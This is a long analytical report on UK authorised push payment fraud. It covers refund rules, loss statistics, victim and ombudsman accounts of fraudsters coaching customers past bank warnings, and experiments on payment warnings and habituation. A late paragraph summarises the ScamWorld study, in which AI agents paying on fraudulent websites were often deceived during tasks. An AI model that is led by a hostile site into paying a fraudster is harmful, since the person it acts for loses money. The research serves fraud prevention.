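A firm can also refuse to refund a customer who, through gross negligence, ignored a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam, reported it late, would not answer reasonable questions or would not involve the police. It cannot use these grounds, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that a firm can reject a claim if it has evidence that the customer was complicit.

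Gross negligence is a demanding standard, so victims who click past a warning do not automatically lose the refund. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88 per cent of the losses in claims that qualified. They rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had taken too little care. Nearly a third of the 438,300 claims did not qualify, for reasons that include civil disputes.

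Under the rule, approval counts as evidence that the customer made the payment, but doesn't settle whether the customer was at fault. The rule puts most of the cost on the two firms, which can change their warnings, monitoring and account checks. The prospect of a refund could make customers less careful, but the regulator sees no sign of a significant change and cites the low number of rejected claims. That is weak evidence, because the number also depends on how readily firms allege gross negligence, and customers can become much more careless without being grossly negligent.

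### A 21 per cent fall and a 19 per cent rise

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule. The resulting paper, *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, reports that APP losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. It estimates that the policy cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year and concludes that the benefits probably exceeded the costs. Yet UK Finance's figures show that losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025.

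In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) explains that the two bodies date losses differently. Frontier uses the date of the payment, whereas UK Finance uses the date the firm closed the claim. Suppose an investor pays a fake fund in June 2023, discovers the fraud in January 2025, and the firm closes her claim that March. Frontier would count her loss in 2023 and UK Finance in 2025.

They also compare different periods. Frontier compared the year after the rule began with April to December 2023, while UK Finance compared 2025 with 2024. UK Finance also counts some losses that Frontier leaves out, including those from international payments and from larger businesses.

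The wider scope explains only part of the increase. UK Finance's figure for losses through Faster Payments alone rose by 20 per cent in 2025, from £384.2 million to £460.9 million. Losses from business accounts fell, so excluding them would make the rise steeper. International losses rose by 40 per cent to £69.6 million, but they account for only about £20 million of the £92 million increase. Differences in how payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are counted may matter more, though UK Finance does not list these payments separately.

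The true fall was probably smaller than 21 per cent, because some losses from the later period were still missing from the data. Frontier collected its data between December 2025 and February 2026, for payments up to September 2025. Victims had therefore had about two years to discover the frauds in its baseline, but only a few months to discover the latest ones, and romance and investment scams can take years to come to light.

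Late discovery can't explain all of the increase UK Finance reported, however. Investment and romance losses rose by £71 million in 2025, but purchase and advance fee losses also rose, by £42 million, and buyers usually notice fairly soon when goods don't arrive. Some of that increase could reflect better reporting. Firms returned 78 per cent of purchase scam losses in 2025, up from 62 per cent in 2024, which gave victims more reason to claim. If people were making far fewer scam payments from October 2024, the number of claims closed should eventually fall too, but it had not fallen by the middle of 2026.

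It is also uncertain how much of any fall the rule caused. The rule applied to almost every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group and instead looked at whether the evidence supported each step by which the rule could have reduced fraud. The largest reductions came at firms with the highest previous fraud rates. These firms had the strongest incentive to improve, but unusually high rates also often fall back towards the average without any intervention. Losses at the 14 largest banking groups had already fallen by 18 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, before the rule took effect. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, or the fall may have had other causes. Frontier concludes that the rule was not the only reason firms acted.

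There is good evidence that victims now get more of their money back. Frontier found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The regulator's figure is higher, at 88 per cent, because it counts only claims that qualify. The evidence that the rule reduced fraud is weaker. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a formal consultation on the policy is due in December 2026.

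### The people who stopped

UK Finance estimates that its members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. It gives no equivalent estimate for APP fraud. Someone who reads a warning and cancels the payment loses nothing, so UK Finance records no case.

Loss figures can't show how well confirmation steps perform, because they count only the payments that went through. If 1,000 people facing a fraudulent payment reach the confirmation screen and 900 stop, the banks record 100 cases. If only 110 people reach it and ten stop, the banks also record 100, even though 90% of people stopped in the first example and about 9% in the second.

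UK Finance's tables also leave out what each victim saw on screen. Of two victims of the same type of scam, one might have seen a name mismatch and a specific warning, and the other a match and a general reminder about fraud. The tables also don't count genuine payments that customers abandoned after a false alarm, so a bank could reduce its recorded losses by scaring customers away from fraudulent payments with warnings that also deter legitimate ones.

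## Victims' accounts: how the approval was obtained

Interviews give some evidence of what customers believed when they approved a payment, which loss figures don't record. For Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams*, the research agency Basis interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud in July and August 2022. Five had experienced impersonation scams, five investment scams, five purchase scams and five romance scams, and all had lost at least £500. Interviewers held a 30-minute call to gain each person's trust, then spent 90 minutes going through the fraud. They used an "emotions wheel" and drawing exercises to help people describe how they had felt.

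Twenty interviews can show how a fraud works, but not how common each tactic is. The victims also described their state of mind during the fraud only after learning the truth, three of them more than 18 months later. Which?, a British consumer organisation, was campaigning for mandatory refunds, so it had an interest in showing that careful people could fall for these frauds.

Which? divides a scam into four stages:

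1. **The opportunity.** The fraudster reaches someone who is tired, worried or distracted.
2. **The scam.** The fraudster builds a believable identity by imitating someone trusted or by forming a relationship.
3. **The payment.** The fraudster creates urgency and coaches the victim past the bank's checks.
4. **The aftermath.** The victim discovers the fraud and has to deal with the loss, the bank and often a sense of shame.

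The bank's confirmation step comes late in the payment stage. By then the fraudster may have had months to prepare the approver.

### How the victims' doubts went away

Susan (Which? changed the names) was 64 and caring for her father, who had just left hospital. A fraudster posing as her daughter messaged to say she had dropped her phone down the toilet and needed £2,240 for a loan repayment due the day before. Susan wondered what the loan was for, but felt she had no time to look into it. She thinks a bank cashier asked whether the request was genuine, but by then she was sure it was.

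Other victims took their time. Mark, 41, spent months checking a woman who sold cheap tablets online before he paid her £550 for an iPad that never arrived. He read her reviews, looked through the reviewers' profiles and found the business address on an online map. When he asked for more proof, she sent photographs of a warehouse, shipping details and bank statements. Each check made him more confident, but nearly all the evidence came from the seller or from places where a fraudster could plant it.

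Asking the fraudster directly worked no better. Ruth, 54, asked a caller who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department how she could know he wasn't a fraudster. He praised the question and listed her recent transactions. Kevin, 59, tested a woman he had met on a dating site with questions about obscure 1980s bands, and she always had an answer. When he asked whether she was genuine, she cried, and he felt guilty for doubting her.

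Some fraudsters raised the possibility of a scam before their victims did. The man who rang Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, told her to compare his number with the one on her bank's website. The numbers matched because he had faked, or "spoofed", his caller ID. He then said the matter was private, so she asked her sister to leave the room. Remi, 30, kept a fake investment to himself because the fraudster had told him that only ten people could take part. Francesca, 63, hid an online romance because she didn't want her family to think she was desperate.

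### Coaching past the bank's screens

Ruth lost £9,000 to a caller who stayed on the line while she made the payment, telling her what each screen would show and what to press. He also told her when to expect the fraud warning and said that they needed to override it.

A correct prediction like this can make the caller more believable because it suggests inside knowledge, although anyone can learn the order of the screens by opening an account. Aliyah's caller told her to pay in instalments so that the "hacker" wouldn't notice, and promised to remove the warning after the first instalment. The warning did not appear again because the bank showed it only for the first payment to a new payee, but Aliyah took its absence as a sign that he controlled her account.

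Bella, 29, lost £7,750 to an investment scam. The fraudsters told her to leave the words "coin" and "crypto" out of the payment reference, saying that some countries restricted trading. She thought they were helping her avoid a bureaucratic problem, but they were hiding the purpose of the payment from her bank.

### Mr C and the four warnings

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between UK financial firms and their customers, and publishes its decisions without the customers' names. Its ombudsmen can often listen to recorded calls and read messages, so they depend less on memory than an interviewer does. But they see only disputed cases, and they are deciding who should bear a loss, not how well a warning works.

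The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937* concerns Mr C, a company director who banked with Zempler. In November 2024 he received a call about attempts to use his card. He didn't recognise the number, so he asked the caller to ring back from one associated with the bank. The second call came from a number that matched one he found online. The caller knew his company's name, his address and the last four digits of his card. The supposed fraud was in a part of the country he had recently visited. The caller told him to move the company's money to a new account to protect it.

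Mr C sent £23,500 to a stranger's account. Zempler said that he had passed four warnings on the way.

| Point in the payment | What the bank told him | How he got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing "Pay" | Zempler would never ring customers to ask them to move money to a safe account. | He probably closed the message. |
| Adding a payee | Criminals may pose as a trusted company. "Is someone on the phone asking you to make this payment?" | He probably answered "no". |
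| Choosing a purpose | Bills may be fake, and fraudsters may change the account details on them. | He had chosen "paying for a bill", so most of the warning was about a different scam. |
| Name check | The name he had typed was not the name on the account. | He doesn't remember. The caller may have explained it away. |

If he had answered "yes" to the question about the phone call, he would next have seen a message saying that this was a scam and that he should hang up. This was the best warning, but it appeared only if he answered honestly, and the fraudster was dictating his answers.

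The ombudsman accepted that two of the warnings were directly relevant, but pointed out that Zempler showed them routinely and had no specific concern about this payment. None of the warnings mentioned spoofing, which was the main reason Mr C trusted the caller. He also believed that the warnings and the caller both came from Zempler, so he had little reason to trust the warnings over the caller. Unlike a written message, the caller could respond to his worries as they arose. The ombudsman ruled that Mr C had not been grossly negligent and told Zempler to refund the company, less the excess.

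### Mrs B recognised the scam her bank described

Mr and Mrs B, the customers in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6332340*, heard a much more specific warning. They had answered a social media advertisement for a trading platform, and the platform's representatives coached them on what to tell their bank. In September 2024 Santander stopped a £19,999 transfer to an account in their own name elsewhere and spoke to Mrs B, who said the money was for savings.

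The Santander employee told Mrs B about frauds in which a "broker" gets customers to move money through their own accounts, promises high returns on cryptocurrency and has them take out loans. The employee added that fraudsters tell customers to lie to the bank. Mrs B denied that any of this applied to her and said she was "too scared" to invest in cryptocurrency. Afterwards she messaged the fraudsters that the call had been hard to listen to, because the employee had "pretty much summarised our situation with you guys!"

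Mrs B had understood the warning and seen that it matched her situation, but she took it to the fraudsters, who reassured her. A week later Santander questioned an £11,000 transfer. She said it was for foreign currency, then that the couple might buy a second home abroad. The bank warned her again about the same kind of fraud, and she again denied that she was moving money on to investments.

The ombudsman found the warnings relevant and proportionate, and refused a refund because further warnings were unlikely to have worked. An investigator at the service had earlier argued that Santander should have asked the couple to bring evidence to a branch, but the ombudsman thought the fraudsters would have prepared them for the visit.

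In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN-5779387*, an investment fraudster told Ms L to say that her payments were for home renovations. The Co-operative Bank wasn't satisfied with her answers on the phone and asked her to take her loan paperwork to a branch. The loan was real, and the branch staff had no concerns.

### Mr A was asked four times whether he had been told to lie

Mr A was over 80 when a caller claimed to be investigating fraud inside the Co-operative Bank. The caller told Mr A to help trap the culprit by sending money from his own account, and to tell nobody. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698*, Mr A sent £12,013 in two payments in July 2024.

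The bank held both payments and spoke to Mr A four times. In each call, an employee asked whether anyone had told him to lie or coached him, for example by posing as the police or the bank and telling him to move money somewhere safe, and warned that if so, it was fraud and he should ring the police. Each time, Mr A said no. He said he was paying his builder, and explained how he had found the builder and what work the builder had done. The fraudster was listening, and seems to have cut off one call when the bank asked about the invoice. Mr A rang back with a convincing answer.

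The bank could hardly have asked a clearer question, but the fraudster's story gave Mr A a reason to answer it falsely. If he believed that someone in the bank was a criminal, lying to its staff would have seemed like part of helping the investigation.

The ombudsman thought the warnings should have made Mr A think twice, and refused him a refund. Mr A and Mr C had both obeyed someone who claimed to be acting for their bank, and both had misled the real bank, but only Mr C got his money back, partly because Mr A was covered by the older voluntary code. That code let a bank refuse to refund customers who had no reasonable basis for believing the fraudster, even if they had not been grossly negligent.

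Open questions did expose the fraud in another case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6124152*. Mrs G told Santander that she was buying cryptocurrency on her family's advice. An employee asked how she had found the exchange, how she bought the currency and how she could see it on the platform. Her answers were vague. The employee told her that she seemed to be misleading the bank and was probably being scammed, and Mrs G eventually told the truth. Customers can rehearse a "no" more easily than an account of something they have never done, but Mr A's detailed story about his builder shows that a well-prepared customer can do both.

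### Why suspicion doesn't always lead to refusal

Before the bank spoke to them, Mr C had accepted the goal of rescuing his company's money, and Mr A that of catching a thief. James Roberts, who runs fraud and scam prevention at Australia's Commonwealth Bank, says in CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) that "by the time you're making the payment, the deception has already been successful." A customer in that position often sees the bank's question as another obstacle, and the fraudster as the person helping them past it.

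Under the approver's decision rule, the goal makes a large difference. The householder's threshold for refusing was about a 1 per cent chance of fraud, because a false refusal would cost her only £40. Mr C believed that refusing would cost him about £23,500, as much as paying a fraudster, because thieves would empty his account. His threshold was therefore 50 per cent, so he could be quite suspicious and still think that paying was safer. Hanging up and ringing the number on his card would have been far better than paying or refusing, but the caller told him there was no time.

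Fraudsters didn't need Miss S to believe their story to get her to approve payments. In April 2025 she reported a social media investment to NatWest as a scam. The bank explained that someone had hacked her friend's account and that she should never pay money to receive money, and she agreed. The fraudsters then told her that she would lose everything unless she paid more, and over the next week she made four more payments, totalling £1,200. The ombudsman in the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5749988* thought she was trying to recover her losses despite the risk, and judged her grossly negligent.

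Surveys suggest that a large minority of scam victims have doubts. Commonwealth Bank surveyed 3,157 Australians in January 2026, and CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of the scam victims among them had suspected a scam but gone ahead. CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* gives a figure of 22 per cent for victims over 65. So most victims reported no suspicion that a confirmation step could have reinforced. More than half said the scam worked because it seemed legitimate.

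The survey also found that 87 per cent of victims made no independent check before realising it was a scam. Many thought a check was unnecessary, or didn't know how or where to make one. The bank's announcement doesn't give the same figure for people who avoided a scam, which would make this one more informative. It says only that those people most often spotted warning signs, remembered advice or took steps to verify the request.

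Commonwealth Bank also surveyed 1,126 employees, managers and business owners. The scams they faced typically resembled the fake email from the householder's builder, asking them to change payment details or approve a transfer. Where such scams succeeded, 42 per cent of employees and 20 per cent of managers had felt suspicious, according to CommBank's *Smarter than your boss?* (2026).

The same survey suggests that people who become suspicious usually refuse. It found that 76 per cent of employees and 53 per cent of managers had spotted a scam in time to prevent it. If these are shares of the people who faced one, then of every 100 employees, 76 stopped the scam and about ten of the other 24 were suspicious but went ahead. Suspicion therefore led to refusal almost nine times in ten among employees, and about 85 per cent of the time among managers. On this rough estimate, managers did worse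 mainly because fewer of them became suspicious.

An employee who does go ahead may be weighing different risks from the employer's. The company bears most of the loss from a fraud, but an employee who holds up an urgent request that turns out to be genuine has to face the senior manager who made it. Stress may also play a part. Respondents reported high stress in 59 per cent of workplaces where scams succeeded and 38 per cent where they failed, though people who have lost their employer's money may remember the period as more stressful than it was.

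### Scarcity, trust, appearances and haste

Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the Payment Systems Regulator, names four main weaknesses that fraudsters exploit:

- **Scarcity:** people who lack money or company are readier to believe an offer that would supply it.
- **Trust:** people tend to believe authorities and familiar names.
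- **Plausible appearances:** people judge whether something is genuine by how closely it resembles the real thing.
- **Haste:** under pressure, people decide quickly and emotionally.

Axiom reviewed existing research and did not study victims directly, so its list offers only plausible explanations. They fit some of the accounts well. Lyla, 41, whom Which? also interviewed, was working 12-hour shifts and her husband was out of work when a fraudster using her sister's number offered her quick returns. The review also describes how people look for evidence that they have made the right decision. Fraudsters can supply that evidence, as the fake platform did by showing Mr and Mrs B large profits.

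Haste cannot explain Mark's case, because he spent months checking. Mr C's and Ruth's accounts do not fit well with Axiom's argument that impersonators depend little on plausible detail because they usually lack the information to survive close scrutiny. Mr C's caller knew his card digits, and Ruth's caller answered a direct challenge by listing her recent transactions.

### How the stories came apart

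Many victims discovered the fraud when they came across something the fraudster couldn't control. Ruth went to her branch for an appointment the caller had supposedly made, and the bank had no record of it. Lyla eventually saw her sister in person. Katie, 52, had sent £4,000 to a man she met online. Her brother became suspicious and messaged the man, who then blocked her. Mr C grew worried when he received codes for card payments to recipients he didn't know, and asked his wife, who suspected a scam.

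CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of scammed employees had not discussed the matter with a colleague before realising it was a scam. Among victims who never spoke to anyone, about a third said they were embarrassed, a similar share thought it unnecessary, and a similar share believed they could handle it themselves. The last two answers are consistent with believing the scammer's story. The bank recommends talking to someone, but a survey can't show how many victims this would have saved.

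People who stop at the first warning are as rare in this evidence as in the loss figures. A Santander customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6190711* comes close. He had already made several payments when the bank questioned a transfer of £13,000. Nobody had coached him, and he realised that it was a scam.

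## Experiments on payment warnings and repeated prompts

Loss figures do not include the people who stopped at a warning or the genuine payments that the warning deterred, but an experimenter can count both. If the experimenter assigns confirmation screens at random and knows which payments are fraudulent, they can compare the groups to measure how many false approvals each screen prevents and how many false refusals it causes.

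### Three payments and eight banking apps

For *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023), Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca recruited 15,888 UK adults through online survey panels, and 8,958 completed the whole task. The body that sets technical standards for UK open banking commissioned the work and funded it with a levy on the nine largest current account providers.

Each participant considered three payments: an invoice for a remodelled kitchen, a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue bill from HMRC, the UK tax authority. One of the three, chosen at random, was fraudulent. It shared most of its details with the legitimate version but contained signs of a scam, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit the message. Participants read the supporting emails or invoices, then opened a mock banking app and either paid or cancelled.

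Participants' choices affected their earnings. They earned half the value of a legitimate payment they made and lost the full value of a fraudulent one. Cancelling a legitimate payment cost them a sum stated in the scenario, while cancelling a fraudulent one cost nothing. The researchers paid them £1 for every £1,000 earned in the survey, and nobody could finish below zero.

The researchers built eight versions of the app by switching three features on or off:

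- **Targeting:** the app collected more information about the payment and displayed warnings mainly when it rated the payment as risky. Without targeting, everyone saw the usual warnings.
- **Buttons:** prominent buttons let the payer cancel, save the payment for later or ring the bank. The researchers call these "calls to action".
- **Loss messages:** extra text stressed how much money the payer could lose.

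According to Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), a preliminary report on the same experiment, the standard version closely followed Santander's app. Each participant used one version for all three payments. The table's figures for the other versions are the standard version's results plus each version's measured effect.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Legitimate requests paid |
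|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard, with loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard, with buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard, with both | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted, with loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted, with buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Targeted, with both | 6% | 49% |

The version that prevented the most fraud combined targeted warnings with buttons. It cut the share of people who paid the fraudster from 22 to 4 per cent, a fall of 81 per cent, but legitimate payments also fell, from 57 to 50 per cent. Loss messages reduced the number of victims by only 18 per cent on the standard app and made no measurable difference when added to the targeted app.

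Targeting alone did not reduce fraud. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people may need an easy way to cancel more than they need further information about fraud. Someone who already distrusts the seller may carry on because the screen leads to "pay", and a cancel button reminds them that they can stop.

The buttons reduced legitimate payments by about 15 percentage points in both the targeted and standard apps. The targeted app started with more legitimate payments, probably because the researchers had removed needless warnings, so it also ended with more. This gain depends on the app rating payments accurately. When it wrongly flagged some legitimate payments, people completed about 3 percentage points fewer of them. The researchers did not test an app that missed frauds, as a real bank's system sometimes would.

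More than two-fifths of recruits did not complete the task. Among those who did, the eight groups were similar in size, age, income and use of online banking, so it is unlikely that one version did well merely because its more careless users had left.

### Which frauds the screens stopped

The fake laptop sale deceived 33 per cent of users of the standard app, about twice as many as the kitchen invoice or the tax demand. Targeted warnings with buttons reduced that to 5 per cent. For the kitchen invoice, which resembles the householder's case, these warnings cut the share of users who paid from 16 to 3 per cent.

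Loss messages on the standard app reduced laptop fraud by 8 points but had no clear effect on the tax scam. The researchers suggest that people facing a tax demand fear legal trouble more than losing the money. In the targeted app, laptop fraud was about 4 points higher with loss messages and invoice fraud was about 2 points lower, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The loss messages also seemed to wear off. They reduced the share of victims from 27 to 19 per cent when the fraud came first, but made no difference when it came third. Targeted warnings with buttons kept working, cutting the share of victims from 27 to 5 per cent when the fraud came first and from 18 to 1 per cent when it came third.

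The researchers attribute the messages' fading effect to people becoming desensitised to them. But users of the standard app also got better at avoiding fraud over the three payments, which left less room for a message to help. The estimates for the first and third positions each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the evidence of fading is suggestive at best. Three payments in one sitting are also a mild test of repetition compared with years of using the same banking app.

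Older participants were more cautious in general. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, those aged 65 or over were 3 percentage points less likely to pay the fraudster, but also 23 points less likely to complete a legitimate payment. A bank that measured only fraud might conclude that these customers were good at recognising scams, when many were simply refusing to pay.

Users did not seem to mind the extra friction. When the app had targeted warnings, buttons and loss messages, 72 per cent said they would prefer it to their own bank's, against 68 per cent for the standard version. The researchers found no significant difference in the time people took, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an extra minute or two per payment. Asking people whether they had read the warnings would have revealed little about whether the warnings worked, since 89 per cent of standard-app users said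 they had read them and 22 per cent still paid the fraudster.

Open Banking also reported early results from a second experiment, in which people started a payment in another company's app and then authorised it in their bank's. When both the name check and the scam warning appeared in the bank's app, 20 per cent of participants paid the fraudster. When the name check appeared in the first app and the warning in the bank's, 26 per cent did. Putting both in the first app made no clear difference. The finding is tentative because only 1,478 of a planned 3,000 people had taken part. It is still relevant to payments by AI agents, where the agent's app and the bank could each display part of the evidence.

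### One fraud in 10,000 payments

A third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives a real rate of about one in 10,000. That figure covers all payment fraud, including stolen cards, but it is a reasonable starting point for estimating how the best version of the app would perform in ordinary use.

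Take a million payment requests, of which 100 are fraudulent and 999,900 are legitimate:

1. With standard warnings, 22 of the 100 frauds succeed. With targeted warnings and buttons, 4 do. The new screen stops 18 frauds.
2. With standard warnings, people complete 57 per cent of legitimate requests. With the new screen they complete 50 per cent. The difference is 7 per cent of 999,900, or about 70,000 payments.

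For each fraud stopped, nearly 3,900 people fail to make a payment they should have made.

This assumes that one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, but official rates count frauds that succeeded. Suppose instead that a million payments have already passed the standard warnings, 100 of them fraudulent. Cutting the share of fraudulent payments that go through from 22 to 4 per cent would stop about 82 of those frauds. The accompanying drop from 57 to 50 per cent for legitimate payments would stop about 123,000 of them, or 1,500 for every fraud stopped.

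The two errors can also be compared in money. UK Finance's figures for 2025 imply an average loss of about £1,100 per fraudulent payment. Stopping 18 of those would save about £20,000, or 29p for each of the 70,000 abandoned payments. The second calculation gives a saving of 74p. If a bank applies the new screen to every payment, it does more harm than good if the average abandoned payment costs the people involved more than that, counting lost time, late fees and builders going unpaid.

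### Why the true cost is probably lower

Akesson and colleagues regard their estimate of the harm to legitimate payments as an upper bound, because they had told participants at the start that some payments might not be legitimate. Open Banking adds that some legitimate scenarios may have looked suspicious. Even with the standard app, participants refused 43 per cent of legitimate requests, far more than customers would refuse in ordinary banking.

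The payoffs in the tax scenario also suggest that participants were unusually wary. The bill was for £1,345.90, and anyone who failed to pay a genuine one could lose £5,000. In real money, paying a fraudster cost £1.35, while refusing a genuine bill cost £5 and a missed reward of 67p. Under the decision rule set out earlier, a participant who cared only about earnings should have paid unless they were more than 80 per cent sure that the bill was fraudulent. Yet 83 per cent of those who saw the fraudulent bill in the standard app refused it. Many people probably treated the task as a test of spotting the scam.

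Someone who saves a payment for later may still make it. The householder might postpone her builder's invoice, ring him and pay the next morning. Participants in the three-payment survey could not return later to payments they had saved, so the experiment could not show how many would have gone on to pay.

The same wariness could also inflate the benefit. People already looking for a scam are likely to use a cancel button well, but a customer who trusts the seller may not notice it. The researchers apply the upper-bound argument only to the downside. Both effects might be smaller in ordinary use, and we can't tell from the experiment which would shrink more.

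Targeting improves the balance far more reliably, because it raises the share of frauds among the payments that trigger a warning. If the experimental effects held, using the new screen for 1,000 payments like those to Guavapay, nearly 11 per cent of them fraudulent, would stop about 20 frauds and 62 legitimate payments. That is about three legitimate payments stopped per fraud, compared with 3,900 when the bank warns everyone. The screen would stop as many frauds as legitimate payments if 28 per cent of the payments were fraudulent.

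Axiom Economics also favours reserving warnings for riskier payments. This would deter fewer legitimate payments and avoid the routine warnings that get customers used to tapping through automatically. Axiom suggests that where a warning appears may matter too, since buyers might take more notice of it on the marketplace, before deciding to buy, than in the banking app afterwards.

### Newer trials

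Akesson and colleagues used a simulation because fraud is so rare that a trial in a live banking app might need many millions of payments, and banks would still miss unreported fraud. Axiom Economics found relatively little research on whether warnings that succeed in simulations also work in practice.

At least two teams have registered trials that could help. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) describes an online experiment by researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to assign 3,000 people to one of four mock apps. Just before the confirmation step, each app would show general fraud tips, tips about the specific scam, a visual warning or nothing extra. The researchers also planned to measure whether the tips made people overconfident. The trial was due to end in May 2025, but its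 registry entry contains no results.

Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams*, registered a much larger trial with about 150,000 users of a major Chinese payment platform. They planned to compare a general reminder, a reminder tailored to the payment, a spoken warning, a 15-minute wait and a block that users could lift by verifying their information. They would count completed payments, fraud complaints and the money involved. The registry entry lists dates in August 2023 but no results. Because all five groups were to receive an intervention, the trial would show which worked best but not whether any worked better than doing nothing.

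A trial in Uganda did measure real losses, though it tested training rather than a confirmation screen. *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) covers 27,162 mobile money users, some of whom played an interactive audio story over the phone in which they practised spotting and responding to scams. Six to nine months later, the trained users were losing 20 per cent less money to fraud. Text message reminders had no effect on people without the training. Practice seems to have helped where reminders alone did not, perhaps because users had already rehearsed a response.

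Some recent experiments put an AI agent in the payer's place. In *ScamWorld* (2026), agents carried out tasks on websites, some of them fraudulent. When the researchers asked whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97 per cent of the fraudulent ones, but during tasks they stopped and reported a problem only 75 per cent of the time. When asked, they also identified 95 per cent of the sites that had previously deceived them. The two tests used different instructions, so the agents may not have noticed the danger while working.

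The researchers then added a short note to the user's request, warning the agent that some sites might be scams and telling it to check before paying. Across three models, the share of fraudulent sites that deceived the agents fell by 24 percentage points, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Even a small drop in legitimate completions matters when fraud is rare. If fraud affected one task in 10,000, the note would prevent about 30,000 legitimate completions for every 24 frauds it stopped.

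### How quickly people stop looking

Software users see far more prompts than bank customers see fraud warnings, and researchers have studied how users' attention declines with repetition. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants viewed repeated security warnings inside a functional MRI scanner, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three viewings.

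Psychologists explain habituation as a form of learning. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and if they look similar enough, the person relies on memory instead of reading. This saves effort when nothing has changed, but it fails when a familiar-looking prompt contains a new account number.

A table in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, lists several earlier experiments that measured that failure. In 2013 Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialogue box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. A year later the team found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that people remembered how they had answered earlier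 browser warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

Most of these experiments packed an unrealistic number of warnings into one session, so Vance and colleagues ran two longer ones. In the first, they recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. In the second, participants saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their own mobile devices over three weeks. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over time, so habituation affected their behavior as well as their attention.

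Both experiments also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. The researchers had earlier tried 12 variations and chosen the four that held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the box jiggle and making it zoom in. People got used to these warnings more slowly and still heeded them at a high rate at the end of the three-week experiment. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), an announcement by the university where the lead researchers worked, puts the improvement at about 20 per cent.

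A changing design can make the householder look at the prompt again, but it doesn't show her whether the account number is right. A red, jiggling box would also be a poor way to present a request that reads only "pay the builder's invoice". If a bank used the design for every routine payment, it would draw her attention to payments that didn't need it. Three weeks is a long time for an experiment, but people use the same banking apps for years and might eventually get used to the jiggling too.

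### Warnings that interrupt

Attention to a warning also depends on what else the person is doing. In *More Harm Than Good*, a study that used a brain scanner, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) found that participants' brain activity in response to a security message was much lower when it interrupted another task than when the message was all they had to deal with. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, from the BYU Marriott School of Business, reports that 87 per cent of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code.

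The researchers found that people paid more attention to a message when it appeared after a video, while a page loaded or after they had finished using a website. A developer can usually schedule a software update for such a moment. But a warning about an insecure connection has to appear immediately (The Register, 2016). So does a fraud warning, which is of little use once the money has gone.

A bank has some choice about when to interrupt a payment. It could ask about the purpose before the customer starts copying account details, or show the warning on a separate page after the typing is done. Timing is harder when an agent asks the householder for approval, because she gave it the task so that she could do something else, and almost any request will interrupt her. A requester who knows this could exploit it by asking when she is busy. The Register suggests the opposite for fake pop-ups,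 which might get more attention if scammers showed them at a quiet moment.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

An approver can read every prompt and still overlook a fraud because frauds are so uncommon. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a task designed to resemble airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool became quicker to decide that nothing was there, even though the tools were no harder to see.

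Experts show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted breast scans with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half the cases were cancerous, they missed 12 per cent.

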